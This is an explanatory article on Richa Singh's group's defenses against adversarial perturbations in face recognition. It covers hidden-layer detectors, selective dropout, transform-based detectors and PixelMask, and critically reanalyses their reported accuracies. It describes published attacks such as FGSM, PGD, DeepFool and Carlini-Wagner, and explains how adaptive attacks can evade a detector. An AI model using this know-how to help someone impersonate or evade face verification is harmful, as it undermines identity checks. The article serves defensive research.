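# Richa Singh's methods for detecting and defending against adversarial perturbations

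## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what must a defense against one show?

An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to an image so that a recognition system gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since published many attacks and defenses against them.

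Richa Singh, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur and earlier at IIIT-Delhi, has worked on such defenses with Mayank Vatsa, Akshay Agarwal, Gaurav Goswami and Nalini Ratha. Between 2018 and 2021 they published a detector that examines a network's hidden layers (the stages between the image and the answer), a detector and denoiser built on classical image transforms, and PixelMask, which adds masked images to a network's training data. Goswami, then affiliated with both IIIT-Delhi and IBM, is first author of the hidden-layer work, Agarwal is first author of the other two, and Singh is a co-author of all three.

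### How small changes add up

An image reaches a network as a list of values, at least one per pixel. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class according to the total. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this case to explain why tiny changes can do so much damage. Suppose an attacker may shift each value by at most ε. The attacker moves the total furthest by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, because every shift then pushes the total the same way. The total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The same ε therefore has a greater effect on a larger image.

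In a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 per pixel is hard to see. If every weight has size 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.0001 to the total, but all 10,000 together contribute 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.01. A classifier can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail on a perturbation of equal size.

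Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. In the paper's best-known illustration, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

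In face verification, the system decides whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into a list of features, and the system accepts the pair if the lists' similarity exceeds a threshold. A perturbation shifts one of the lists. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, distinguish two aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants a false match with a legitimate user, which might unlock that user's phone or authorize a payment. In obfuscation, the attacker wants a false non-match with their own earlier photographs. Agencies use face matching to stop one person from getting several passports or driver's licenses under different names, and a false non-match there hides the person's identity.

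### The attacks

The attacks used to test defenses differ mainly in how they search for a perturbation and how they measure its size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's error L, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

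Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the limit after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs for each image ended at very similar levels of error. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

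DeepFool sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and searches for the smallest one that changes the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured perturbations about five times smaller on average than those from FGSM.

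A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of images. Whenever the pattern did not yet fool the network on an image, they added the smallest change that made it do so. A single pattern, limited to changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, changed the label of 93.3% of validation images on CaffeNet and 78.9% on GoogLeNet. An attacker can reuse a finished pattern on new images without computing a new one.

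The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trades off success against size. It minimizes the squared distance between the original and altered images plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. EAD, short for elastic-net attack, adds one more term. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, write the problem as

minimize c·f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

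where x₀ is the original image, f is the penalty for not yet fooling the network, and c and β are weights. The β term adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, which favors perturbations that leave many pixels alone. With β = 0 the formula is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

All six attacks use a network's gradients. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, also tested five visible distortions that need no gradients: thin black lines across the picture, noise that flips high-order bits in random pixels, and black masks over the eyes, the forehead and brows, or the beard region. The group calls these adversarial too because they also cause errors, but they are a different kind of problem. A black bar over the eyes removes information that any recognizer could use. In the group's tests, it also reduced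 a commercial matcher's rate of accepted true matches to zero on both face collections, even though that matcher does not use deep learning. So a detector's success on black bars is weak evidence about its performance on DeepFool or EAD, whose changes a person would not notice.

### Where a defense can act

The most direct defense is to reject perturbed images. This requires a detector, a second classifier that sorts incoming images into clean and perturbed. Every false alarm means rejecting a legitimate user. Goswami and colleagues looked for a way to repair flagged images partly because rejection raises the number of images a system fails to process.

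Repair, or mitigation, can filter the perturbation out of the image or change how the network responds to it. Filtering can also damage a clean photograph. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that purify only the images a detector has flagged, to avoid rejecting more genuine users.

The remaining option is to train a sturdier network. In adversarial training, the developer generates perturbed images against the network during training and teaches it the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a contest between two optimizers:

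min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each image x with correct label y, the attacker picks the perturbation δ from an allowed set S that most increases the network's error L. The developer picks network weights θ that keep the average of this worst-case error low. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows that the choice of training perturbation matters. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

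Singh's group has worked in all of these places. Their hidden-layer method detects and then repairs. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey from outside the group, describes it as a detector that uses intermediate filter responses, followed by a specific form of dropout (switching off parts of the network). The method in *Image Transformation-Based Defense Against Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Learning Models* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) also detects and repairs, but it works on the image and leaves the network unchanged. PixelMask, from *Cognitive data augmentation for adversarial defense via pixel masking* (2021), acts only in training. It has no detector, and unlike adversarial training, it creates the extra images by masking pixels.

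### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually report verification performance as the genuine accept rate (GAR) at a 1% false accept rate (FAR), where a false accept means a false match. Suppose a tester has 1,000 genuine pairs, each showing one person twice, and 10,000 impostor pairs. The tester sets the threshold so that 100 impostor pairs pass, which is an FAR of 1%. If 800 genuine pairs also pass, the GAR is 80%. The tester then perturbs some of the photographs, recomputes the scores and resets the threshold to keep the FAR at 1%. If only 300 genuine pairs now pass, the GAR has dropped to 30%.

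In one experiment, Goswami and colleagues drew grid lines on half of the images in PaSC, a collection of point-and-shoot photographs, and the GAR of the open-source network OpenFace at 1% FAR fell from 39.4% to 10.1%. A drop like this can come from lower scores for genuine pairs or from higher scores for impostor pairs, which force a stricter threshold, so the GAR alone is not enough to tell which kind of error the attack caused.

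Detectors need a different measure, such as the equal error rate (EER). A stricter detector misses fewer perturbed images but flags more clean ones by mistake. The EER is the error rate at the setting where the detector makes both mistakes at the same rate. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 clean images and misses 100 of 1,000 perturbed ones, its EER is 10%. Its accuracy at that setting is 90% for any mix of clean and perturbed images, because both groups have the same error rate.

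A detector that flags each image at random with probability p has a false-alarm rate of p and a miss rate of 1 − p. These rates are equal only when p is one half, so random flagging has an EER of 50% and an accuracy of 50% at that point. A detector with 50% accuracy at EER is therefore no better than chance at detecting the perturbation, and one with 60% accuracy is much closer to chance than to a usable detector.

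Even a detector with a good EER can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are perturbed, a detector with an EER of 10% will catch about 9 of them and raise about 999 false alarms.

### Easier and harder tests

In the easiest test, the developer trains the defense on one known type of perturbation and tests it on new images with the same type. Passing shows that the perturbation leaves a trace that a classifier can learn. But the classifier may also have learned something specific to that set of photographs, such as its lighting or compression. Testing on a new database, with different people and cameras, helps rule this out.

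An unseen attack is a type of perturbation that was absent from the defense's training data. Testing on unseen attacks is closer to real use, since a defender cannot list in advance everything an attacker might try. The test is harder when the new type differs more from those in training. The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD solve nearly the same optimization problem, so a defense that trains on one and succeeds against the other has shown only limited generalization.

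Tests of a defense also differ in how much the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside of the target, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a white-box attacker knows all of it, including the weights. Black-box attacks can still succeed because perturbations often carry over from one network to another. Universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on the network VGG-19 fooled five other networks on more than half to nearly three quarters of images, depending on the network. Full access still helps the attacker a great deal. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small object photographs, kept 64% accuracy against black-box attacks and 46% against white-box ones.

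Kilany and Mahfouz include the defense in what a white-box attacker knows. But experimenters can easily give an attack full access to the classifier and leave out the detector. The attack is then white-box only with respect to the classifier.

An adaptive attack closes this gap because the attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack to defeat both the defense and the classifier. Against a detector, the attacker can add to the Carlini-Wagner formula another penalty that stays positive as long as the detector flags the image. The attacker then searches for a small change that fools both the classifier and the detector.

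An adaptive attack differs from an unseen one, although the defense meets something new in both cases. Suppose a developer trains a detector on grid lines and tests it on DeepFool. The attack is unseen but not adaptive, because DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's label flips, regardless of the detector's score. An adaptive attacker tries to fool the detector, and may use a perturbation type that the detector has trained on.

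A defense that stops existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed to beat it. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner studied why those attacks failed on distilled networks and built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

For this reason, published uses of the word "adaptive" need checking. The abstract of *Cognitive data augmentation for adversarial defense via pixel masking* describes PGD as an adaptive attack. PGD adjusts its steps to the gradients it computes, but the algorithm does not take any defense into account. If the attacker computes those gradients on the PixelMask-trained network, PGD is a proper white-box attack on the defended system, because the defense consists entirely of that training. If the gradients come from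 an ordinary network trained without PixelMask, the attack tests only whether perturbations transfer to the defended one. Against a system with a separate detector, standard PGD targets only the classifier, even when the attacker has full access to the weights.

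## Can a network's hidden layers reveal a perturbed face?

A perturbation that changes a face network's final list of features must also change the outputs of some earlier layers. Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues built a detector on this reasoning in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (2019). They ran clean and distorted faces through VGG-Face, a public recognition network trained on 2.6 million photographs, and examined the responses of its filters, the many small pattern detectors in each layer. When a face had grid lines or a beard-like mask, many filters responded mainly to the added pattern.

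Goswami and colleagues acknowledge two earlier detectors that also use hidden layers. SafetyNet turns the activations (outputs) of a network's final stage into a discrete code and classifies that code. Metzen and colleagues trained a second neural network on features from inner layers. The detector from Singh's group keeps far less information because it reduces each layer to a single number.

### From activations to a verdict

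The developer first needs a record of how the network responds to ordinary faces. The group ran the network on 40,000 random photographs from Multi-PIE, a Carnegie Mellon collection of faces. They then averaged the activations at each position in every layer across the photographs.

When a new image arrives, the detector compares each layer's activations with that layer's averages. It uses the Canberra distance:

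d = Σ |a_z − m_z| / (|a_z| + |m_z|)

Here a_z is the new image's activation at position z, m_z is the average activation at that position, and the sum runs over all positions in the layer. For example, suppose a layer has three activations, the new image produces (2, 0, 5), and the averages are (1, 1, 5). The first position adds 1/3, the second adds 1/1, and the third adds 0/10, so the distance is 1.33.

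Each position adds at most 1 to the Canberra distance, and only the relative difference counts. An activation of 200 against an average of 100 adds 1/3, just as 2 against 1 does. With an ordinary straight-line distance, a few large activations would outweigh the others. On MEDS, one of the test collections, the Canberra distance gave at least 4.6% better detection than the straight-line distance and two other common measures.

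VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances. LightCNN, a smaller face network, yields 13. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, uses these distances to classify the image as clean or distorted. The group trained it on 10,000 clean Multi-PIE faces and 10,000 distorted ones, 2,000 for each of the five visible distortions. A neural network performed 20–30% worse than the SVM.

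The detector has no clean version of the photograph for comparison, so it can only measure how far the image is from an average face. Harmless differences between photographs also change that distance. The group found that very bright or very dark lighting caused false alarms.

### Black bars and grid lines

Goswami and colleagues tested the detector on image collections they had not used to train it. They used 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people from PaSC and 858 frontal photographs of 518 people from MEDS. They distorted half of the images in each test and reported accuracy at the equal error rate, where guessing gives 50%.

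With VGG-Face, the detector reached 99.7–99.9% on PaSC and 84.4–86.8% on MEDS, depending on the distortion. With LightCNN, it ranged from 68.4% for grid lines on MEDS to 93.2% across both collections. Because the people and cameras were new, these results show that the SVM learned more than the quirks of Multi-PIE.

The paper attributes LightCNN's lower accuracies to its smaller number of layers, which gives the SVM fewer distances. The results fit this explanation poorly. LightCNN did better than VGG-Face on four of the five distortions on MEDS. When the group used only the most informative VGG-Face layer, accuracy averaged 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS. All 20 layers together averaged 99.8% and 85.4%, so most of the signal was in one layer.

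General-purpose software had trouble with these distortions. A face image quality measure reached only 53.5–61.8% on the same task. Two existing detectors of adversarial images did better, at 62.1–88.2%. One, adaptive noise reduction, smooths and coarsens the image. The other, Bayesian uncertainty, uses a network's uncertainty when some of its units are randomly switched off.

The group ran a standard face detector on these pictures, and it found a face in only about 60% of them, so some might never reach the recognizer in practice.

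### Perturbations too small to see

The 2019 paper also covers four attacks whose changes are nearly invisible: DeepFool, universal perturbations, the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and EAD. In the main comparison on these attacks, the detector beat the same two competing methods by at least 11% in every case except DeepFool on MEDS, where it led by just over 3%.

The group computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and then applied them to faces, which limits what these tests can show. This method suits universal perturbations, but the other three attacks fit each perturbation to one picture, so a perturbation computed on an ImageNet photograph isn't fitted to the face it alters. An attacker with access to the network would compute the perturbation on the face itself.

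On MEDS, DeepFool did not reduce VGG-Face's accuracy. At a 1% false accept rate, the network accepted 78.4% of true matches on the original images and 78.8% on the perturbed ones. Goswami and colleagues point to the higher image quality of MEDS, and they found that shrinking the images made perturbations more damaging. The use of ImageNet may be another reason. On PaSC, DeepFool cut the share of true matches accepted at the same false accept rate from 54.3% to 28.6%.

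### Attacks missing from the training data

For the harder test, the group trained the detector on every type of perturbation except one and tested it on the omitted type. The photographs were again from new collections. The table gives percentage accuracy for the VGG-Face version and for Bayesian uncertainty. Adaptive noise reduction scored within 1.3 points of Bayesian uncertainty throughout.

| Type left out of training | Hidden-layer detector, MEDS | Hidden-layer detector, PaSC | Bayesian uncertainty, MEDS | Bayesian uncertainty, PaSC |
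| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 56.1 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| Universal | 53.4 | 63.2 | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner l2 | 55.5 | 63.6 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| EAD | 59.2 | 62.7 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| Visible distortions | 58.1 | 53.9 | 37.6 | 32.2 |

The hidden-layer detector's accuracy ranged from 50.6% for DeepFool to 63.6% for Carlini-Wagner. On a set the size of PaSC, chance alone shifts accuracy by about 0.7 points, so the DeepFool result is no different from guessing. The Carlini-Wagner result is better than guessing but still weak. At that setting, the detector would wrongly flag more than a third of clean photographs.

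The Carlini-Wagner result is worse than it looks, because the training data still included the closely related EAD. The VGG-Face detector recognized visible distortions with 84–99.9% accuracy after training on them, but it was close to chance after training only on other perturbations, even though a black bar across the eyes changes a picture far more than DeepFool does. A large deviation from the average activations was not enough for detection, although the group describes the detector as flagging images that deviate substantially. The SVM seems to have learned the particular pattern of distances that each kind of perturbation produces.

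Goswami and colleagues emphasize that their detector beat the other two detectors by at least 12% on MEDS and 16% on PaSC, and conclude that it generalizes better to new attacks. It did make fewer errors under this protocol. But the other two scored below 50% in all ten tests, which is worse than a coin flip, so beating them is no evidence that a detector is usable.

Half of the test images were perturbed, so accuracy well below 50% also means that a detector's scores separate perturbed images from unperturbed ones, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every verdict turns an accuracy of 38% into 62%. With its verdicts reversed, Bayesian uncertainty would have beaten the hidden-layer detector in seven of the ten tests. An image-quality measure in the same paper scored 16.1% on bit noise in PaSC, so the opposite verdicts would have been right 83.9% of the time. A defender could not have known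 to reverse the verdicts without labeled examples of the new attack. Still, the rivals' low scores do not show that they captured less information about the new attacks than the hidden-layer detector did.

According to the paper's closing section, both detection and repair still need to become robust to unseen attacks. The experiments also do not test an attacker who tries to keep the layer distances small.

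### Tests by other groups

In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) compared the hidden-layer detector with several others, including their own. They computed the attacks on faces and trained the older detectors on all six attack types used in the test. For each type, they tested the detectors on 9,164 clean and 9,164 perturbed photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face collection.

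The hidden-layer detector reached 91.3% on PGD, 89.8% on DeepFool and 84.6% on FGSM. It reached 81.1% on SemanticAdv and 76.5% on AdvFaces, two attacks that mainly alter the eyes, nose and mouth. On GFLM, which warps the shape of the face, it was near chance at 53.0%.

These figures support the idea that small perturbations leave a trace in the hidden layers, which a classifier can find after training on the same attack. But the hidden-layer classifier averaged 79.4% over the six attacks, while a plain convolutional network that classified the images directly averaged 97.5%. Deb and colleagues suggest that a face network's intermediate features mostly represent who the person is and contain little that separates perturbed from clean faces. That is plausible, since developers train these networks to tell people apart.

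The comparison has weaknesses. Deb and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they used one fixed threshold for all detectors, which can penalize a detector whose scores need a different cutoff. They also write that they used public code for every method, but they give no link for this one, so it is unclear how closely their version matched the original.

Detectors from outside Singh's group also do poorly on unseen attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) reports a test of LID, another detector that uses hidden-layer activations, after training on FGSM alone. The scores below are the chance that LID ranks a random perturbed image above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, LID scored 82.0% on FGSM but only 52.5–59.3% on seven other attacks. On LFW the drop was smaller, from 76.7% to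 62.1% at worst, and LID did slightly better on one unseen attack than on FGSM. How well such a detector generalizes therefore depends on the photographs as well as the attack.

### Switching off the worst filters

The group's repair step, selective dropout, also uses the hidden layers. It switches off chosen filters when the network processes a suspicious image, whereas ordinary dropout switches off random units during training.

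To choose them, the group took 10,000 Multi-PIE faces in clean and distorted versions and gave each filter a sensitivity score:

s = Σ ‖r(I_k) − r(I′_k)‖

Here r(I_k) is the filter's response to the k-th distorted image and r(I′_k) is its response to the clean version. A filter whose response changes a lot gets a high score. The method picks the layers with the highest total scores and, within them, sets the weights of the most sensitive filters to zero.

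It also smooths the image with a 5×5 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 25 pixels around it. This usually removes a vertical line one pixel wide, since the line covers only five of those 25 pixels, but it leaves a thick black bar that fills the whole window.

The system repairs only the images that the detector flags. The table shows the genuine accept rate at a 1% false accept rate for the visible distortions, and the share of the loss that the repair recovered. The group used MBGC, a third face collection, at two levels of file compression.

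| Network | Collection | Original | Distorted | Corrected | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightCNN | MBGC (8 KB) | 86.9 | 75.4 | 86.2 | 94% |
| LightCNN | MBGC (20 KB) | 88.5 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 83% |
| LightCNN | MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41% |
| LightCNN | PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 30% |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (8 KB) | 51.8 | 44.1 | 49.5 | 70% |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (20 KB) | 52.7 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 71% |
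| VGG-Face | MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 21% |
| VGG-Face | PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 26% |

Repair worked best where the distortions had done little damage. On MBGC, the networks lost 8 to 13 points, and repair recovered most of that. On PaSC and MEDS, they lost 35 to 48 points, and most of the loss remained after repair. Part of that loss probably cannot be recovered, since the masks hide parts of the face.

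Both parts of the method contributed. For LightCNN on the 20 KB version of MBGC, the median filter alone raised the rate from 75.9% to 78.4%, dropout alone raised it to 82.1%, and the two together raised it to 86.4%. But the network also uses its filters to recognize faces, so switching off too many can lower the rate. With VGG-Face on PaSC, switching off 5% of the filters in three layers gave a rate of 24.8%, while switching off 10% gave 19.3%, about the same as the median filter without dropout. On MEDS, the 10% setting was slightly better than 5%, so a developer has to tune the method to the kind of photographs it will receive.

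The 2019 paper gives two different baselines for VGG-Face on the original PaSC images, 54.3% in its table of repair results and 31.2% in its table of distortion effects. With 31.2% as the baseline, the repair would have recovered about 61% of the loss instead of 26%.

The repair recovered almost none of the true matches that VGG-Face lost to DeepFool. On PaSC, the network accepted 54.3% of true matches on the original images, 28.6% after the attack and 28.8% after correction. A variant of the filter score brought the rate to 29.1%. Since the system repairs only flagged images, it is unclear from these results whether the detector missed the perturbed images or the repair failed on them. The group reports that repair carries over between similar distortions, such as from grid lines to bit noise, but says that very different attacks need more research.

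### From the first version to later detectors

The method first appeared in the 2018 paper by Goswami and colleagues, with the same layer averages, distances and selective dropout. That version covered two face collections and only two of the nearly invisible attacks, DeepFool and universal perturbations. The group trained the detector separately for each attack, using just 1,680 faces for DeepFool, each in a clean and a perturbed version. The 2019 paper added MBGC, the Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD and tests on unseen attacks, which showed how poorly the detector handled new perturbations.

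Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022) observe in *DAMAD* that existing detectors generally depend on a particular network, database or training objective. For example, a developer must recompute the hidden-layer detector's averages and retrain its SVM for every new network. To address this weakness, the group's next detector, DAMAD ("Database, Attack, and Model Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation Detector"), replaces the layer distances with features from an autoencoder and texture statistics from convolutional networks. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it.

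Agarwal and colleagues claim that DAMAD works across databases, attacks and network architectures. They tested it on nearly a quarter of a million images from six databases, including PaSC, MEDS, Multi-PIE and general collections such as ImageNet. In the abstract, they say that comparisons with recent detectors show it is effective, but they give no accuracies there. The tests are much broader than those in 2019, but breadth alone does not establish high accuracy on unseen attacks.

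Singh and Vatsa returned to the problem with a detector called CIAI. *Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tests it on networks that predict gender from a face. The earlier method used the layers of a fixed recognition network, whereas CIAI retrains a copy of the gender classifier, a vision transformer, so that its internal features separate clean images from perturbed ones. After training on FGSM, PGD and two kinds of random noise, it detected three unseen attacks with over 99.9% accuracy, but all three are close variants of FGSM or PGD.

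In a second, more demanding experiment on LFW, Jain and colleagues trained CIAI on FGSM, DeepFool and the two kinds of noise. It then correctly classified 95.1% of PGD images and 84.2% of Carlini-Wagner images, although its training included neither attack. However, it misclassified 8.1% of clean images. The task and photographs differ from those of 2019, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are well above the near-chance results of the first detector.

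## Do image transforms and masked training images protect a classifier?

Unlike the hidden-layer detector, a detector that examines only the image does not depend on a particular recognition network. In 2018, Singh's group proposed a simple detector of this kind for universal perturbations. Other researchers later called it UAP-D.

### Finding a fixed pattern

In *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?* (2018), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues detected perturbed images without a neural network. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the pixel values to find the directions in which a collection of images varies most. A support vector machine (SVM) then used each image's positions along those directions as features to classify it as clean or perturbed.

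Universal perturbations suit such a detector because they add the same pattern v to every image. A linear SVM scores an image x by a weighted sum, w·x. After the perturbation, the score is

w·(x + v) = w·x + w·v

so the score of every perturbed image moves by the same amount, w·v. Detection works if this shift is large compared with the ordinary variation between photographs.

Many small pixel changes can add up for a detector, just as they do for an attacker. Suppose the pattern moves each of 10,000 pixels up or down by 10 brightness levels, and the detector uses the pattern itself as its weights. The pattern then shifts the detector's score by 10 × 10 × 10,000, or 1,000,000. If the pixels of clean photographs varied independently by about 50 levels, their scores would typically vary by only 10 × 50 × √10,000, or 50,000. Neighboring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the true margin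 differs.

The group measured how often the detector missed perturbed images, how often it flagged clean ones, and the average of the two error rates. After tests on several databases and network designs, they concluded that detecting universal perturbations does not require complex detectors. That conclusion does not extend to DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, because both compute a new perturbation for each image and there is no common one to find.

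The detector may not work on all universal perturbations either. *Locally optimal detection of stochastic targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2020) acknowledges its low error rates on faces, but objects that the group tested only untargeted patterns, which are designed to cause any wrong label. Such patterns push most images toward a few labels. An attacker who chooses the target label can produce more varied patterns, and the detector's performance on those is unclear.

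### Faint noise in the fine detail

A perturbation without a fixed pattern can still leave traces, because it often changes neighboring pixels in ways that photographs rarely do. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) makes such changes easier to see by separating an image's coarse content from its fine detail. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes a block of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, and computes four numbers:

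- average = (a + b + c + d) / 4
- left–right difference = (a − b + c − d) / 4
- top–bottom difference = (a + b − c − d) / 4
- diagonal difference = (a − b − c + d) / 4

The table shows a nearly flat block, such as a patch of skin, and two ways of changing each pixel by 2 brightness levels.

| Block | a, b, c, d | Average | Left–right | Top–bottom | Diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
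| Clean | 120, 121, 120, 121 | 120.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating noise | 122, 119, 118, 123 | 120.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform shift | 122, 123, 122, 123 | 122.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The alternating noise changes each pixel by less than 2% and doesn't change the average, but it raises the diagonal difference from 0 to 2. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 2 at random, all four numbers typically change by about 1, which is much easier to notice in differences close to zero than in an average of 120.

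The uniform shift does not change the three differences. To capture broader patches of noise, the transform repeats the procedure on the averages, which form a smaller image. A shift that covers one block but not its neighbors then changes the differences at the next scale. A perturbation that varies slowly across the whole image is still hard to detect this way.

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the wavelet transforms of clean and attacked images and found that most of the perturbation was in the fine detail. But hair, grass and woven cloth also have a lot of fine detail, so a simple limit on it would flag many ordinary photographs. A detector therefore has to learn what distinguishes a perturbation from texture.

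### Two transforms and a classifier

In their 2021 transform-based defense, Agarwal and colleagues trained an SVM to detect adversarial images, rejecting the common belief that only deep networks can protect deep networks. Their method searches over a set of well-known transforms, including the discrete wavelet transform (DWT) and the discrete sine transform, and uses the transformed images as features for the SVM. The final detector combines the outputs of two transforms.

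The sine transform describes an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Each wave extends across the whole area the transform covers, so its strength shows how much fine variation there is but not where. A wavelet covers only a small patch, so its strength also shows where the variation is. The two transforms can therefore pick up different traces of the same perturbation.

In a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Vatsa, Agarwal (2020) also used this kind of detector, combining wavelets, texture features and an SVM to distinguish real faces from printed photographs, replayed videos and silicone masks.

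Agarwal and colleagues tested the 2021 detector on objects from the ImageNet validation set and on faces from MBGC. Its accuracy was at least 84.2% when the training and test images came from the same database and at least 80.1% when they came from different ones. The small gap suggests that the SVM learned something about perturbations that holds across databases. But if the detector misclassifies clean and perturbed images at the same rate, 80.1% accuracy means it wrongly flags about one clean image in five.

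The hidden-layer detector also performed fairly well on new databases but close to chance on new types of perturbation. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the transform-based detector generalizes to unseen attacks, but the abstract gives no separate figure for them. It describes the hardest test as a new database combined with perturbations from a network not used in training. A new network does not necessarily mean a new type of perturbation, because an attacker can run the same algorithm on both networks.

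The group's 2019 paper concluded that image quality measures based on wavelet and cosine transforms were poor detectors of its visible distortions. This is consistent with the later result, because those measures were not trained to recognize attacks. Each one reduces the transformed image to a single score that predicts how good the photograph looks, while an SVM can use many transform values and learn from labeled examples which ones a perturbation alters.

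The type of perturbation also matters. A black bar over the eyes removes detail from the area it covers, except along the bar's edges, whereas FGSM adds faint detail across almost the whole image. There is no reason to expect a detector tuned to one of these changes to recognize the other.

Results vary widely even among nearly invisible attacks. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a detector that combines the Fourier transform, another way of splitting an image into waves, with a measure of the image's randomness. The detector was 99% accurate on FGSM and PGD attacks against the small images of CIFAR-10, but only 50% accurate on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks against ImageNet. Both the attacks and the images changed between those tests, so either could explain the drop. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for very small perturbations,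 which should leave fainter traces. The 99% result is therefore weak evidence that a transform will expose other attacks.

### Filtering the noise out

Agarwal and colleagues also used wavelets for mitigation. Wavelet filtering usually transforms the image, shrinks or removes small detail values, and reverses the transform. In the block with alternating noise, a filter that removes every difference of 2 or less leaves only the average, so all four pixels become 120.5. This reduces each pixel's error from 2 to 0.5. Some error remains because the filter also removed the block's own faint gradient.

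A threshold preserves strong edges. A block with 50 in its left column and 200 in its right has a left–right difference of −75, which the filter would keep. If the filter discarded all fine detail, both columns would become 125 and the edge would disappear. However, noise that produces differences above the threshold also stays in the image. The abstract of the 2021 paper reports that filtering was effective against several perturbation methods on several databases, but it doesn't give recognition rates before and after filtering.

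Pramanick and colleagues, at IIT Guwahati, argue that a basic wavelet denoiser doesn't protect well enough against more sophisticated attacks. They also argue against deleting all the fine detail, because classifiers rely partly on it and would make more mistakes on clean images without it. Their system, Trans-Defense, still uses wavelets but adds a deep network that learns which detail to restore.

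The network is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image. It processes the image and its fine detail separately, then combines them with cross-attention, which uses features from one stream to select relevant features from the other. The coarse part of the image becomes the smaller input for the next round, and the network repeats the process at three scales before reconstructing a clean image. Pramanick and colleagues trained this denoiser to minimize pixel-by-pixel error, then froze it and retrained the classifier on attacked images it had processed.

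The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet34 classifier, which scored 92.1% on clean images before any defense. MI-FGSM and BIM, like PGD, take repeated small steps.

| Attack | Denoiser only | Denoiser and retrained classifier | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 84.1 | 61.7 |
| PGD | 74.8 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 68.8 | 84.0 | 58.8 |
| BIM | 73.3 | 83.9 | 63.3 |

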